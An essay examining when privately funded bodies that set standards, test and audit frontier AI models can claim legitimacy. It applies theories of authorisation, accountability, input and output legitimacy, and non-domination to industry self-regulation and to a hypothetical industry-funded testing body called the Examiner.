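# Democratic legitimacy of privately funded institutions governing transformative AI

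## The bodies that write rules for advanced AI, and who pays for them

In September 2026, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an AI safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

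Companies and philanthropists already pay for many of the bodies that write standards for advanced AI, test the models and audit the developers, often where no legislature has acted. Public officials have come to rely on such arrangements. When six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump told reporters that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Private bodies may keep this role even if Congress legislates. In early December 2026 Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, two of which rely on independent verification organisations to examine the models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

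People inside the industry disagree about when an unelected, privately funded body may rightly set rules for everyone else. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea behind SAFA and argued that the money would have to come mostly from industry, because large-scale testing needs scarce talent and a great deal of computing power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the fight is over "who writes them, who gets to participate". Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, though either could still be right. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported both views.

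### The basic terms

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. AI that could do most of the work of a country's offices and laboratories might qualify. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which adopted it in 2016 to define what its AI grants were for. Coefficient Giving's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* allows that a system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. People tend to take the term to mean something milder, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. His charts show a far larger change after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

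A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change. Lawmakers usually want a more fixed definition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the best will probably cross this threshold. Whoever writes the definition exercises power by deciding which companies the rules cover.

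Legitimacy is a body's right to make rules for others, which gives them a reason to comply beyond fear or self-interest. A driver may hand money to both a robber and a parking authority, but owes it only to the parking authority. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those affected that a body has this right, and surveys can measure it. For example, *Explaining Elite Perceptions of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) used a survey of 728 elite respondents in several countries to compare attitudes towards bodies such as the International Monetary Fund.

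Much of the research literature uses "legitimacy" without specifying whether it means perceived or normative legitimacy, which causes confusion. Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Legitimacy Politics* uses the word for the belief that an institution exercises authority appropriately, whereas Binder and Heupel's *The Politics of Legitimation in International Organizations* describes a separate line of work on normative legitimacy, which is whether the institution deserves that belief. An institution can have one without the other, just as a crowd may trust a referee who has taken a bribe or boo an honest one. A poll in which most people trusted an AI standards body would therefore establish its perceived legitimacy, but not whether it has the right to make rules.

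This section uses Mark Bovens's narrow definition of accountability, from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a tennis club's treasurer presents the accounts at the annual meeting (information), members question the spending (debate), and they then approve the accounts or elect somebody else (judgement with consequences). A treasurer who only pins the accounts to the noticeboard is transparent but not accountable in this sense, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consultation also falls short, because it gathers views before a decision without making anyone answer for it afterwards.

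Bovens allows the obligation to explain to be self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example, so scrutiny that an AI company volunteers for can still count as accountability. The consequences also needn't come from the forum itself. An ombudsman who can only publish findings may still be effective if a parliament acts on them. Whether a voluntary AI audit provides accountability therefore depends on whether anyone can question the company about the results and whether the company can face consequences if they are bad.

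Delegation means that a public authority hands a defined task to another body and keeps the power to correct the work or take the task back. A city council delegates when it hires a private firm to tow illegally parked cars and can cancel the contract. When companies fill a gap that a legislature has left, nobody has delegated anything to them, even if their work is useful. A body can still be accountable without delegation. Bovens points out that courts hold people to account without having given them their jobs.

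Capture happens when the regulated industry or another special interest, by its own efforts, steers rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its interests.

### Six kinds of body

Standards bodies are organisations whose committees agree on technical specifications, usually by consensus and formal vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes international standards as consensus documents that recognised bodies approve and then review every few years. The best-known publisher is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO is funded mainly by their subscriptions and by sales of the standards. This income doesn't include the salaries that companies pay many of the experts who draft the standards.

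In a multistakeholder initiative, companies, civil society groups and sometimes governments share decisions. The Partnership on AI is a clear example. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, lists its founders as Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and IBM. Founding companies provided its initial funding, and foundations have contributed since. Most of the member charities and universities don't contribute comparable sums.

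A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. In the strong form, a public agency supervises it. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, is funded mainly by the firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. SAFA's planners modelled it on FINRA, but without a supervising agency.

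Third-party assessors are outside auditors, evaluators or verifiers that examine an AI developer's models or safety practices. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that also sells accredited AI assessments, is one such assessor and earns its income from clients. Demand for assessors is about to grow because the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, though Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), sees a loophole in the deal and asks in *Schellman CEO*, a column for Fortune, who audits the auditors. Her firm would gain if the answer led to demand for accredited assessors, but the question is fair.

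Philanthropic institutes do research, draft proposals and train people who later work in government or in companies. Coefficient Giving has been among the largest donors to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Philanthropic institutes like the Centre rarely issue rules, but they influence rule-makers by supplying ideas and staff.

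Some companies create boards to judge their own conduct. Meta, for example, funds the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about which posts stay up on Facebook and Instagram. Wong writes that the board started work quickly, has wide discretion and isn't tied to one country's laws, but that relying on Meta's money casts doubt on its independence and long-term survival.

### Where the money comes from

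"Industry-funded" covers several quite different arrangements. What separates them is mostly who could turn off the tap, and how easily.

| Kind of money | How the body gets it | Who could stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the regulated | Firms pay for a membership, licence or assessment that they need | The public authority, if the law makes firms pay; the client, if it can choose another provider | FINRA; Schellman |
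| Voluntary company gifts | Companies contribute because they want the body to exist | Any contributor, when it next decides whether to pay | Frontier Model Forum |
| Foundation grants | A foundation pays for a project or a few years of work | The foundation, when the grant runs out | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Endowments | A donor hands over capital and the body lives on the returns | Nobody, if the donor can't take the gift back | Many older universities and foundations |
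| Public money | A government pays out of taxes | The legislature, through the budget | The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The first row combines two opposite kinds of pressure, so it needs the most care. Nearly every US broker that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA, so a broker that resents a fine can't take its fees elsewhere, but an AI company that dislikes its auditor's report can look for another auditor next year.

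Voluntary funding is an even weaker guarantee. The Frontier Model Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* describes the forum as an "industry-supported non-profit" that identifies best practices, supports research and helps share information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and its members are free to leave. Hassabis says that funding for a testing body should come mostly from industry, so it matters a great deal that he doesn't say whether companies would have to pay or who would set the amount.

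An endowment protects a body from its donor, but it also lets the body ignore outsiders, because it no longer depends on anyone for money. Few AI bodies have one. The Oversight Board comes closest, since Meta paid $130 million into a trust for it in 2019, but the board spends that money as it goes and Meta has had to add more. Publicly funded bodies are vulnerable too, because a government can cut a testing centre's budget if it dislikes a finding, or give the centre too little to do its job in the first place.

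### Six questions to ask of any such body

Besides asking who funds these bodies, readers can ask six other questions about them. The answers are mostly matters of fact, so people who disagree about private rule-making can still agree on them.

1. Who authorised the body? It may be a legislature, the members themselves or a single company. Members can agree to bind each other, but it's much less clear why their agreement should bind a competitor or a member of the public who never joined.
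2. Who pays? The useful part of the answer is usually whether the payer can stop, and what would happen to the body if it did.
3. Who decides? Payers and deciders can be different people. An industry can cover the whole budget of a body and still hold a minority of the votes.
4. What does it publish? Nobody can contest a rule or a test result without seeing it. Publication supplies the first of Bovens's stages and none of the others.
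5. Who can overturn a decision? A court, a public agency or an independent appeal panel can correct mistakes that the body would rather not admit. If only the body itself can do so, its critics have to rely on its goodwill.
6. What makes it bind? Law is the clearest case, but contracts, insurers and large customers can make a "voluntary" standard almost impossible to refuse. The harder it is to refuse, the better the other five answers need to be.

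Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies six questions from political theory to six AI governance arrangements and rates each answer from "strong" to "failing". The US system for approving medical devices that use AI is rated strong on accountability, because companies must report problems, expert committees debate the evidence and the regulator can order a recall. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, as Rost says, and another could reasonably score the borderline cases differently.

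### The questions applied to a medical regulator

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the register of doctors, is a useful test because fees from the doctors it regulates supply most of its income. A doctor who stops paying loses the registration needed to practise. Parliament first authorised the GMC in 1858 and now does so through the Medical Act 1983. The Privy Council, a formal arm of government, appoints the six doctors and six lay members who govern it.

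The GMC publishes its professional standards, the register and its tribunals' decisions. A struck-off doctor can appeal to the courts, and a separate public watchdog can go to court if it thinks a tribunal has been too lenient. The law makes all this binding, since it is a crime to falsely claim to be a registered doctor.

On the second question, the GMC is just like the industry-funded bodies that critics of AI self-regulation worry about, because doctors' fees pay for it. Its answers to the other five questions set it apart, but those answers used to be worse. Until 2009 doctors elected a majority of the council. After an inquiry into the murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman criticised the GMC for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety, the government replaced the elected majority with appointed members, half of them lay, while doctors continued to pay the fees.

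## What makes an unelected body's rules legitimate

The government could take control of the General Medical Council (GMC) away from doctors because the GMC's powers came from Parliament. Nobody outside the industry could do the same to a body that AI developers set up among themselves by contract. Political theorists disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that a body without a mandate from the people it governs has no right to make rules, however good the rules are. Others think that good results, fair procedure or openness to challenge can partly make up for the lack of a mandate.

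An invented example helps to separate these views. Suppose five developers of frontier models set up a body called the Examiner and fund it through annual fees. By contract, each developer gives the Examiner 30 days to test every new model before release. If its staff find a serious danger, such as practical help with making a pathogen, they can delay the release until the developer fixes the problem. The developers appoint five of the nine directors, and those five pick the other four from universities and charities. The Examiner publishes a one-page summary of each decision. A developer can ask the directors to reconsider, but nobody can appeal to an outside body. Some real proposals for industry-funded regulators also include a 30-day testing period.

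### Authorisation

Under the most familiar test, authorisation, a body may make rules for people only if those people or their chosen representatives gave it the power. The premise is that adults are equals and nobody is born with a right to give others orders, so that right has to come from the people who must follow the orders.

Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, apply this test to AI developers. They reserve the term "democratic agent" for someone who decides on laws or policies for others and has the authority to do so. Citizens can give that authority directly, as when EU voters elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when elected governments appoint members of the European Commission. Even a company that faithfully conveyed citizens' concerns in an international negotiation would not qualify, because neither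 citizens nor their elected governments had authorized it to decide for them.

The five developers did give the Examiner authority, but only over themselves. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules and so has a reason to follow them whether or not she thinks each one sensible. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason. In the same way, a member company that thinks the Examiner has misjudged its model still has a reason to accept the delay. A sixth developer that never signed has no such reason, and neither do members of the public, who never agreed to the rules.

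A party can also sign an agreement without consenting freely. Buchanan and Keohane argue that consent confers authority only when it is substantially voluntary, and they doubt that a weak state's membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) qualifies, because staying out would harm it so much. A small developer would be in a similar position if all its customers insisted on the Examiner's approval.

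Public bodies don't pass this test perfectly either. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature creates an agency, and the agency's staff make most of the decisions. Buchanan and Keohane point out that popular control becomes nominal somewhere along this chain. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes every public agency represents the will of the people, but it does little to justify the authority of the Examiner, which isn't on any such chain. A private body can be on one, as the International Committee of the Red Cross is when it monitors humanitarian law under a mandate from the Geneva Conventions. Erman and Furendal observe that governments typically give such mandates to charities and other civil society groups rather than to companies.

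### Companies and their private constitutions

Technology companies influence AI policy without any mandate. Erman and Furendal attribute this influence to epistemic authority, meaning that others trust the companies to judge what counts as knowledge about AI, and to market authority, which comes from their economic weight. Charities and campaign groups more often have moral authority, because people generally approve of their aims.

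Erman and Furendal call the prospects of companies with market authority becoming democratic agents "bleak", but they leave open a lesser role, the "agent of democracy". An agent of democracy strengthens values such as transparency, accountability and inclusion in its own decisions, without deciding on anyone else's behalf. They think AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that scrutinises automated decisions, may already be one. Companies could become agents of democracy too, if their commitments are more than an attempt to win customers' trust. The Examiner would fit the description much better if it published its full test results instead of one page.

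On this view, though, no amount of openness would reduce the democratic deficit, since openness improves only the conditions for later democratisation. This conclusion depends on treating authorisation as all or nothing. Someone who thinks democracy is a matter of degree could reply that a company gives up a little control when it lets outsiders challenge its decisions, and that this reduces the deficit by the same amount. Erman and Furendal would probably answer that the company can take the control back whenever it likes.

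In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) makes a related objection to "constitutions", the documents of principles that some developers write to steer how their models behave, including what the models will refuse to do. Abiri accepts that these documents can make a company's decisions more consistent and less arbitrary, but objects that they lack a link to an identifiable political community. A careful procedure may justify how a company uses its power over what people can ask and learn, but it can't justify the company having that power.

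Abiri means perceived legitimacy, so his argument is partly a prediction that people won't accept private constitutions as rightful. His main evidence is social media. Platforms let far more people publish, yet the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. But Abiri also reports a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that in China the mere form of law, without rights guarantees or independent courts, raised perceived legitimacy even for online censorship, though by less than fair and respectful treatment did. People can evidently come to accept rules they had no hand in writing. Abiri plausibly expects such acceptance to be fragile in democracies, where people are used to more, but the Chinese evidence can't confirm this.

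Abiri proposes a constitution with public authors. A legislature, an agency or a regulator supervising an industry code would adopt the rules through a public procedure, publish its reasons and revise the rules at intervals. Panels of citizens could propose changes, and the adopting institution would have to accept them or explain why not. Abiri would limit this to systems with large effects on speech, opportunity or legal outcomes. Developers sell the same model in many countries, and he doubts that people everywhere would recognise a single global text as theirs, so he suggests a base set of rules with local additions.

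### Which people?

Both the authorisation test and Abiri's remedy depend on being able to say who "the people" are. Theorists give two main answers. Some hold that everyone who has to obey the rules should have a say, and others that everyone the rules affect should.

The verdict on the Examiner depends on whether its legitimacy is judged by the people subject to its rules or by everyone it affects. Only the five developers are subject to its rules, and all five agreed. But the Examiner also affects customers who wait longer for a product, competitors, patients who might benefit from a delayed medical model, and anyone who could catch a disease that a model helped someone make. Many of them live in countries with no frontier developer.

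Being subject to a rule is fairly easy to establish, and it captures what is objectionable about unauthorised power, which is that somebody gives orders to people who never agreed to take them. Being affected is a much looser condition. If a new café opens next to mine, it may ruin me, but I don't get a vote on whether it opens. This test is also circular, because who is affected depends on what the body decides, and somebody has to settle who takes part before it decides anything. The problem is worse with AI. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that the public around a general-purpose model keeps changing as new uses appear. They conclude that different decisions should be open to different publics and to different degrees.

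Erman and Furendal prefer the wider answer and want those affected to have an equal say, directly or through representatives. Buchanan and Keohane take a position between the two. They define legitimacy in terms of the people subject to an institution's rules, but they also complain that democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect foreigners whose interests are at stake. An Act of Congress approving the Examiner would therefore settle the question of its legitimacy for Americans but change little for Kenyans or Brazilians.

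For safety testing, the wider answer seems better, though it is vague. The Examiner exists to protect people outside the companies, so it can hardly tell them that its decisions don't concern them because it never gave them an order.

### Results, participation and process

There is no worldwide electorate to authorise a governing body, so some theorists look for legitimacy in what a body achieves. Most of them use the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy. Rules have input legitimacy when participation, chiefly through elections, makes them respond to what citizens want. They have output legitimacy when they solve problems for the people who live under them. In *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014), Scharpf matches the two to Abraham Lincoln's phrases, government "by the people" and "for the people".

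Scharpf thought that a democracy needs both. But he concluded that the European Union's legitimacy had to rest mostly on output, because Europeans neither elect an EU government directly nor share a strong common identity. A defender of the Examiner could similarly argue that if nobody can hold a world election on AI testing, it seems reasonable to judge the Examiner by how many dangerous releases it prevents and at what cost.

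Judging a body by its results only works where people agree on what counts as a good result. Suppose the Examiner holds back a tool that would speed up drug discovery because of a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody will misuse it. Whether that is a success depends on how much risk is worth taking for new medicines, which no test of the model can settle. Erman and Furendal object to judging AI governance by outcomes alone because this treats the goals as given and ignores who chose them.

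Output legitimacy is also unreliable in bad times. Scharpf reports that average trust in the EU fell from 57 to 33 per cent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, during the financial and euro crises. Trust measures perceived legitimacy, and the crises also damaged trust in national governments, so the fall doesn't show that a lack of citizen input was to blame. But voters who are angry with a national government can replace it, and they had no equivalent way to replace the people running the EU.

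The EU never depended on results as much as this suggests. Scharpf (2003) explained in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that the EU had generally avoided legitimacy problems because its policies rested on broad agreement among governments. Most of those governments answered to voters. The Examiner has no such agreement behind it, so it would need a stronger record than the EU needed to make the same case.

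Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds a third standard, throughput, to input (participation) and output (results). Throughput covers the process between them, including how competently a body works, whether it is accountable and transparent, and how open it is to outside groups. Schmidt argues that good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation can make up for mediocre results, but a good process rarely makes up for a lack of either, and a bad process damages both.

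Schmidt offers this as a way of thinking about the EU and doesn't measure it, but it fits the Examiner well. Careful minutes and regular meetings with charities wouldn't excuse the Examiner for clearing a model that then helped cause an epidemic. But one leaked message showing that a director had rushed the clearance of a former employer's model would cast doubt on every clearance the Examiner had given.

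Public AI rules have similar weaknesses. Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that the EU's AI Act does better on output legitimacy than on input legitimacy, because experts and standards organisations settle much of what the law means in practice. The Examiner's defenders can fairly say that its critics should ask the same questions of public regulators.

### A standard for institutions that nobody elects

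Buchanan and Keohane combine several of these ideas in their account of institutions such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund. They reject the consent of states as a sufficient test of legitimacy, because many states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on. They also reject global democracy as a test, because it is out of reach without a global public that debates common problems and a global government for that public to control.

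They start instead from the purpose of judging legitimacy. People who disagree about justice may all be better off if they support the same institution, but they can't do that if each insists on a perfect one. A useful standard therefore has to be less demanding than justice but still rest on more than self-interest. They propose a standard with five parts.

- **Consent.** Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should continue to agree to the institution. Without this there is a strong presumption against it.
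- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get. A feasible alternative that would do significantly better, without excessive costs of switching, calls its legitimacy into question.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct must roughly match its own procedures and stated goals. The United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq failed badly on this count, since more than half of the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges.
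- **Openness to revision.** Outsiders must be able to get information and use it to challenge the institution, including its goals and its choice of whom to answer to.

None of the three middle conditions is strictly necessary. The more of them an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim.

The last condition rules out the common defence that industry bodies are already accountable. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. The Examiner likewise answers to the five developers, and a director who displeased them might soon lose the job. It would be more accountable in the relevant sense if patients' groups or foreign regulators could also demand answers.

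Outsiders can rarely tell whether a testing body is any good. Buchanan and Keohane suggest watching how it handles information, which is easier to observe. If a used-car seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car, the buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong with it. Likewise, an institution that keeps refusing to release information outsiders need should be presumed illegitimate. AI testing complicates this, since detailed results about pathogens could help an attacker. A testing body can therefore withhold information without being presumed illegitimate, but only where releasing it would be dangerous. The Examiner could show sensitive results to outside scientists with security clearance and publish everything else.

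The Examiner would easily meet the condition of moral acceptability. After a few years, outsiders could judge its integrity by checking whether it had ever delayed a founder's model. But it has no consent from democratic governments and gives outsiders no way to challenge its goals. Buchanan and Keohane designed the standard for institutions that states create, so applying it to a private body goes beyond its intended use. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted it to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public, which suggests that it can apply in other settings.

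### How private certifiers gain authority

Private schemes that certify timber, coffee and fish have tried to win acceptance for decades. Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore studied how they do this in *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (2007), using more than 230 interviews and 21 country studies, mostly about forestry. They define political legitimacy as a community's acceptance of shared rule as appropriate and justified, and deliberately leave each community to decide what is appropriate.

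Some private certification schemes draw their authority from the supply chain rather than from governments. A furniture shop, for example, may insist on certified wood, so the sawmill has to comply. These schemes also involve a wide range of interests, check compliance and penalise violations. The Forest Stewardship Council was arguably the first to work worldwide. Environmental and social groups founded it in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a binding forest convention, and it gives environmental, social and economic interests equal voting weight.

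Bernstein and Cashore describe three phases. The first firms to join are already close to the standard, so they have to change little. The scheme then needs firms that are further from the standard, and those firms want weaker rules, while campaigners want stricter ones because the early members have shown that firms can meet the existing rules. Boycotts, public shaming and rival industry schemes are common at this stage. In the final phase, everyone accepts the scheme as the proper place for debate, and companies and campaigners argue over its rules without threatening to leave. No scheme had fully reached the final phase by 2007.

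Companies and campaigners can learn from each other on the way, and industry schemes sometimes change under pressure. The American forest industry's trade association first gave its own certification programme an external advisory committee. When this didn't satisfy buyers and others in the market, the association created an independent board with control over the rules. The Examiner could take a similar course, but it is barely in the first phase. Its founders wrote its standards, so they are presumably close to them, and its critics have no votes.

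It would also need a substitute for the pressure that furniture shops put on their suppliers. Hospitals and banks could refuse to buy models that the Examiner hadn't cleared, but they would mostly be protecting themselves against leaks and errors. The people at risk from a home-made pathogen aren't customers of anyone in the supply chain.

Acceptance shows only that a body is seen as legitimate, and a community of firms might accept a scheme that kept out competitors. This isn't a flaw in Bernstein and Cashore's account, since they were trying to explain how authority grows. But it limits what an industry body can prove by citing how many firms have signed up.

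### The objection from domination

Even if the Examiner stopped the dangerous models, cleared the safe ones quickly and was accepted by everyone, something could still be wrong on the view associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave with a kind owner is still a slave, because the owner could turn cruel and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination. Rost's test for it is whether anyone has an uncontrolled capacity for arbitrary interference in others' lives. People escape domination when they can challenge, review and override the decisions that affect them. A good ruler who answers to nobody therefore wrongs the people he rules, because their safety depends on his staying good.

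This test differs from the authorisation test because domination concerns who can check power now, not where the power came from. Power can be authorised and still dominate, as in Rost's example of software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. The courts have a public mandate, but defendants can't inspect the company's secret formula or contest what goes into it.

Defenders of the Examiner have a good reply to the complaint about domination. Before the Examiner existed, each developer could release whatever it liked, so the public was already at the developers' mercy. The Examiner adds a second party that can refuse a release and removes no protection the public had, so the complaint ought to be aimed at the developers.

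This is partly right, but the Examiner gains some power of its own. Its approval can reassure legislators who would otherwise have acted, and if smaller developers have to join, it can delay a rival's model just as one of its founders launches a competing one. Nobody outside the industry can correct either abuse.

Cohen and Suzor list three things outsiders need to contest a company's decisions. They must be able to organise, which takes money and technical staff. Power must be divided, so that those who made a decision don't also judge complaints about it. And they need information that the company hasn't selected. Consultation alone is not enough, because the company usually chooses the participants and the agenda, then decides which recommendations are feasible. Votes and polls can also miss a harm that falls mainly on a small group, because the majority may not notice it.

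### Advising, certifying and commanding

So far the Examiner has needed a justification for only one power, the power to delay a release. A body with less power needs less justification. Buchanan and Keohane observe that most philosophers writing about states have in mind a very strong kind of authority, which includes an obligation to obey, the right to use force and the right to keep out competitors. They think this is too strong a notion for global institutions, which generally claim none of these things. By the same reasoning, three things that private AI bodies do need different amounts of justification.

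**Advising** needs no mandate, because anyone may publish an opinion about a model and a developer or minister may ignore it. Advisers should be competent and honest, and should disclose who funds them. Advice becomes a problem when officials hear from nobody else. Erman and Furendal describe an increasingly common claim that AI is too complicated for elected politicians to regulate on their own, and politicians who believe it may treat advice as instructions. Officials are mainly responsible for preventing this by consulting people with different interests.

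**Certifying** means vouching for a fact that others will rely on, such as that a model met a published standard on a given date. Like organic food labeling, it doesn't need an electoral mandate. The certifier needs clear public criteria, accurate tests, enough independence to fail a paying client, and a way to withdraw mistaken certificates. Buyers also need to be free to use a different certifier or none.

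**Commanding** means deciding what somebody else may do. When the Examiner delays a member's model, it commands by consent, like an arbitrator whose ruling two firms have agreed to accept. To delay a non-member's model, it would need legal authority, a mandate, and a right of appeal to an independent court or agency.

A certification requirement works like a command once big customers insist on the certificate. If every large cloud provider refused to host models that the Examiner hadn't cleared, the Examiner would need the same justification as a body that issues commands.

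### Are private rules better than none?

The most common defence of a body like the Examiner is that elected lawmakers ought to make the rules but haven't, and private rules are better than no rules. Defenders who make this second-best argument concede a great deal to their critics, and the argument needs five premises.

1. Frontier models could seriously harm people who had no part in building them, unless somebody sets and enforces rules for their release.
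2. Elected governments won't set adequate rules in time.
3. A privately funded body would reduce the harm, compared with what would happen without it.
4. The private body wouldn't make good public rules less likely or slower to arrive.
5. If no better arrangement is available, a body that reduces serious harm has the right to make rules.

From these it is supposed to follow that the private body has the right to make rules now.

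The first premise is hard to dispute for dangers such as pathogens. "No rules" is an exaggeration, though, because AI developers are subject to criminal law and claims for damages like anyone else. But these mostly work after the harm is done, and no developer could pay for the damage a pandemic would cause.

The second premise is a forecast, and its truth varies from place to place. California and the EU have already legislated, and Congress has serious bills before it. It also matters who is making the argument. Erman and Furendal mention that OpenAI lobbied lawmakers during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A company that works to weaken a law is badly placed to cite the law's weakness as a reason for private rules. The Forest Stewardship Council's founders were better placed because they were campaigners, not timber companies.

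Evidence could settle the third premise, but certification schemes give some reason to doubt it. Bernstein and Cashore found that early members tend to be firms that would have behaved well anyway, so the schemes change little at first. The Examiner might do better, because each new model may have dangers that the last one lacked and even a careful developer can miss them. The number of releases it changed would be informative, unlike the number of its members.

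Supporters and critics disagree most about the fourth premise. Bernstein and Cashore describe industries that first responded to campaigners by defending the status quo and, when that failed, set up less demanding schemes of their own. They also say that competition between schemes and growing public awareness could push governments to act, though they thought this unlikely at the global level. Either could happen with AI. The Examiner's founders could make the premise more credible by promising in its charter to hand over its test data, methods and staff to a public regulator if one is set up.

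The fifth premise is false as it stands. A passer-by may break a window to rescue a child from a burning house, and the owner shouldn't stop her, but the rescue doesn't give her the right to run the household. Similarly, reducing harm in an emergency gives a body permission to act, but it isn't enough to give it the right to make rules that others must follow even when the body is wrong.

Buchanan and Keohane offer a tighter version of the fifth premise. An institution that fails one or two of their substantive conditions may still count as legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if going without it would be bad enough, and if it has the resources and the will to correct its faults. With this version, the argument supports a narrower conclusion. The Examiner may test and delay its members' models for now, provided that it is actually working on its lack of outside accountability.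 Its claim to that authority weakens as soon as a better public arrangement becomes feasible, even if its own performance hasn't changed.

### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Verdict on the Examiner | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by those subject to the rules | Passes, while only willing members are bound | Developers who can't afford to refuse |
| Authorisation by those affected | Fails | A mandate from elected governments, ideally more than one |
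| Input | Fails | A real public say in what it tests for |
| Output | Unknown until it has a record | Dangerous releases stopped at a reasonable cost |
| Throughput | Weak | Published reasons, and directors whom the developers don't choose |
| Standard for global institutions | Doubtful | Government consent and openness to outside challenge |
| Acceptance in the market | Too early to tell | Critics who choose to argue inside it |
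| Non-domination | Fails | An independent appeal open to people outside the industry |

Two possible futures for the Examiner show how deep the disagreement goes. In one, it keeps its present constitution and over ten years stops three models that would have done great harm, making almost no mistakes. In the other, Congress gives it a mandate and the courts hear appeals from anyone with a serious complaint, but its overworked staff clear a model that helps a criminal group poison a city's water. The first Examiner does well on output but fails on authorisation and domination. The second does well on domination and, at least for Americans, on authorisation, but fails on output.

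How much weight results should get depends partly on the kind of decision. Almost everyone wants to keep pathogens out of criminals' hands, and an appeal after an epidemic can't undo the deaths, so there is a good case for giving results more weight there. But if the Examiner starts delaying models because its directors think the models' answers on abortion or immigration are biased, there is no agreed result by which to judge it, and the public would have good reason to ask who gave five companies and their nominees the right to decide.

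## What elected governments have decided, delegated and left open

The argument that private rules are better than none assumes that elected governments have left a gap. People use "gap" for four different situations. A legislature may have never considered a matter, considered a rule and rejected it, delegated the job to someone else, or wanted to act but been blocked. What a body like the Examiner may do depends on which of these has happened.

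### Four situations that look like a gap

A private body can write rules for its members without overruling anyone if the legislature has never considered the matter. Until recently, this was roughly the case for limits on using AI to do AI research. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December 2026, is the first bill to directly address the pace of such research. If developers had agreed on limits in 2025, they would not have contradicted any federal lawmaker, but they would have had to treat those limits as provisional, because legislators keep the right to decide a matter even if they take it up late.

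When a government rejects a proposed rule, it has decided the question rather than left it open. If a town council votes down a ban on garden bonfires, for example, it has decided that people may light them. Neighbours can still agree among themselves not to, and can campaign for another vote, but a residents' association can't fine people. Developers may likewise hold themselves to a stricter standard than the law does, but they may not use their joint control of something everyone needs, such as cloud computing, to force the rejected rule on outsiders.

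In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee, which wanted the moratorium, had rewritten it so that states would have to comply to get certain federal broadband money. It can be hard to tell what a legislature has rejected, because members also vote against bills that are badly drafted or too expensive, but this case is unusually clear. An industry body therefore can't claim that Congress meant to keep the states out of AI.

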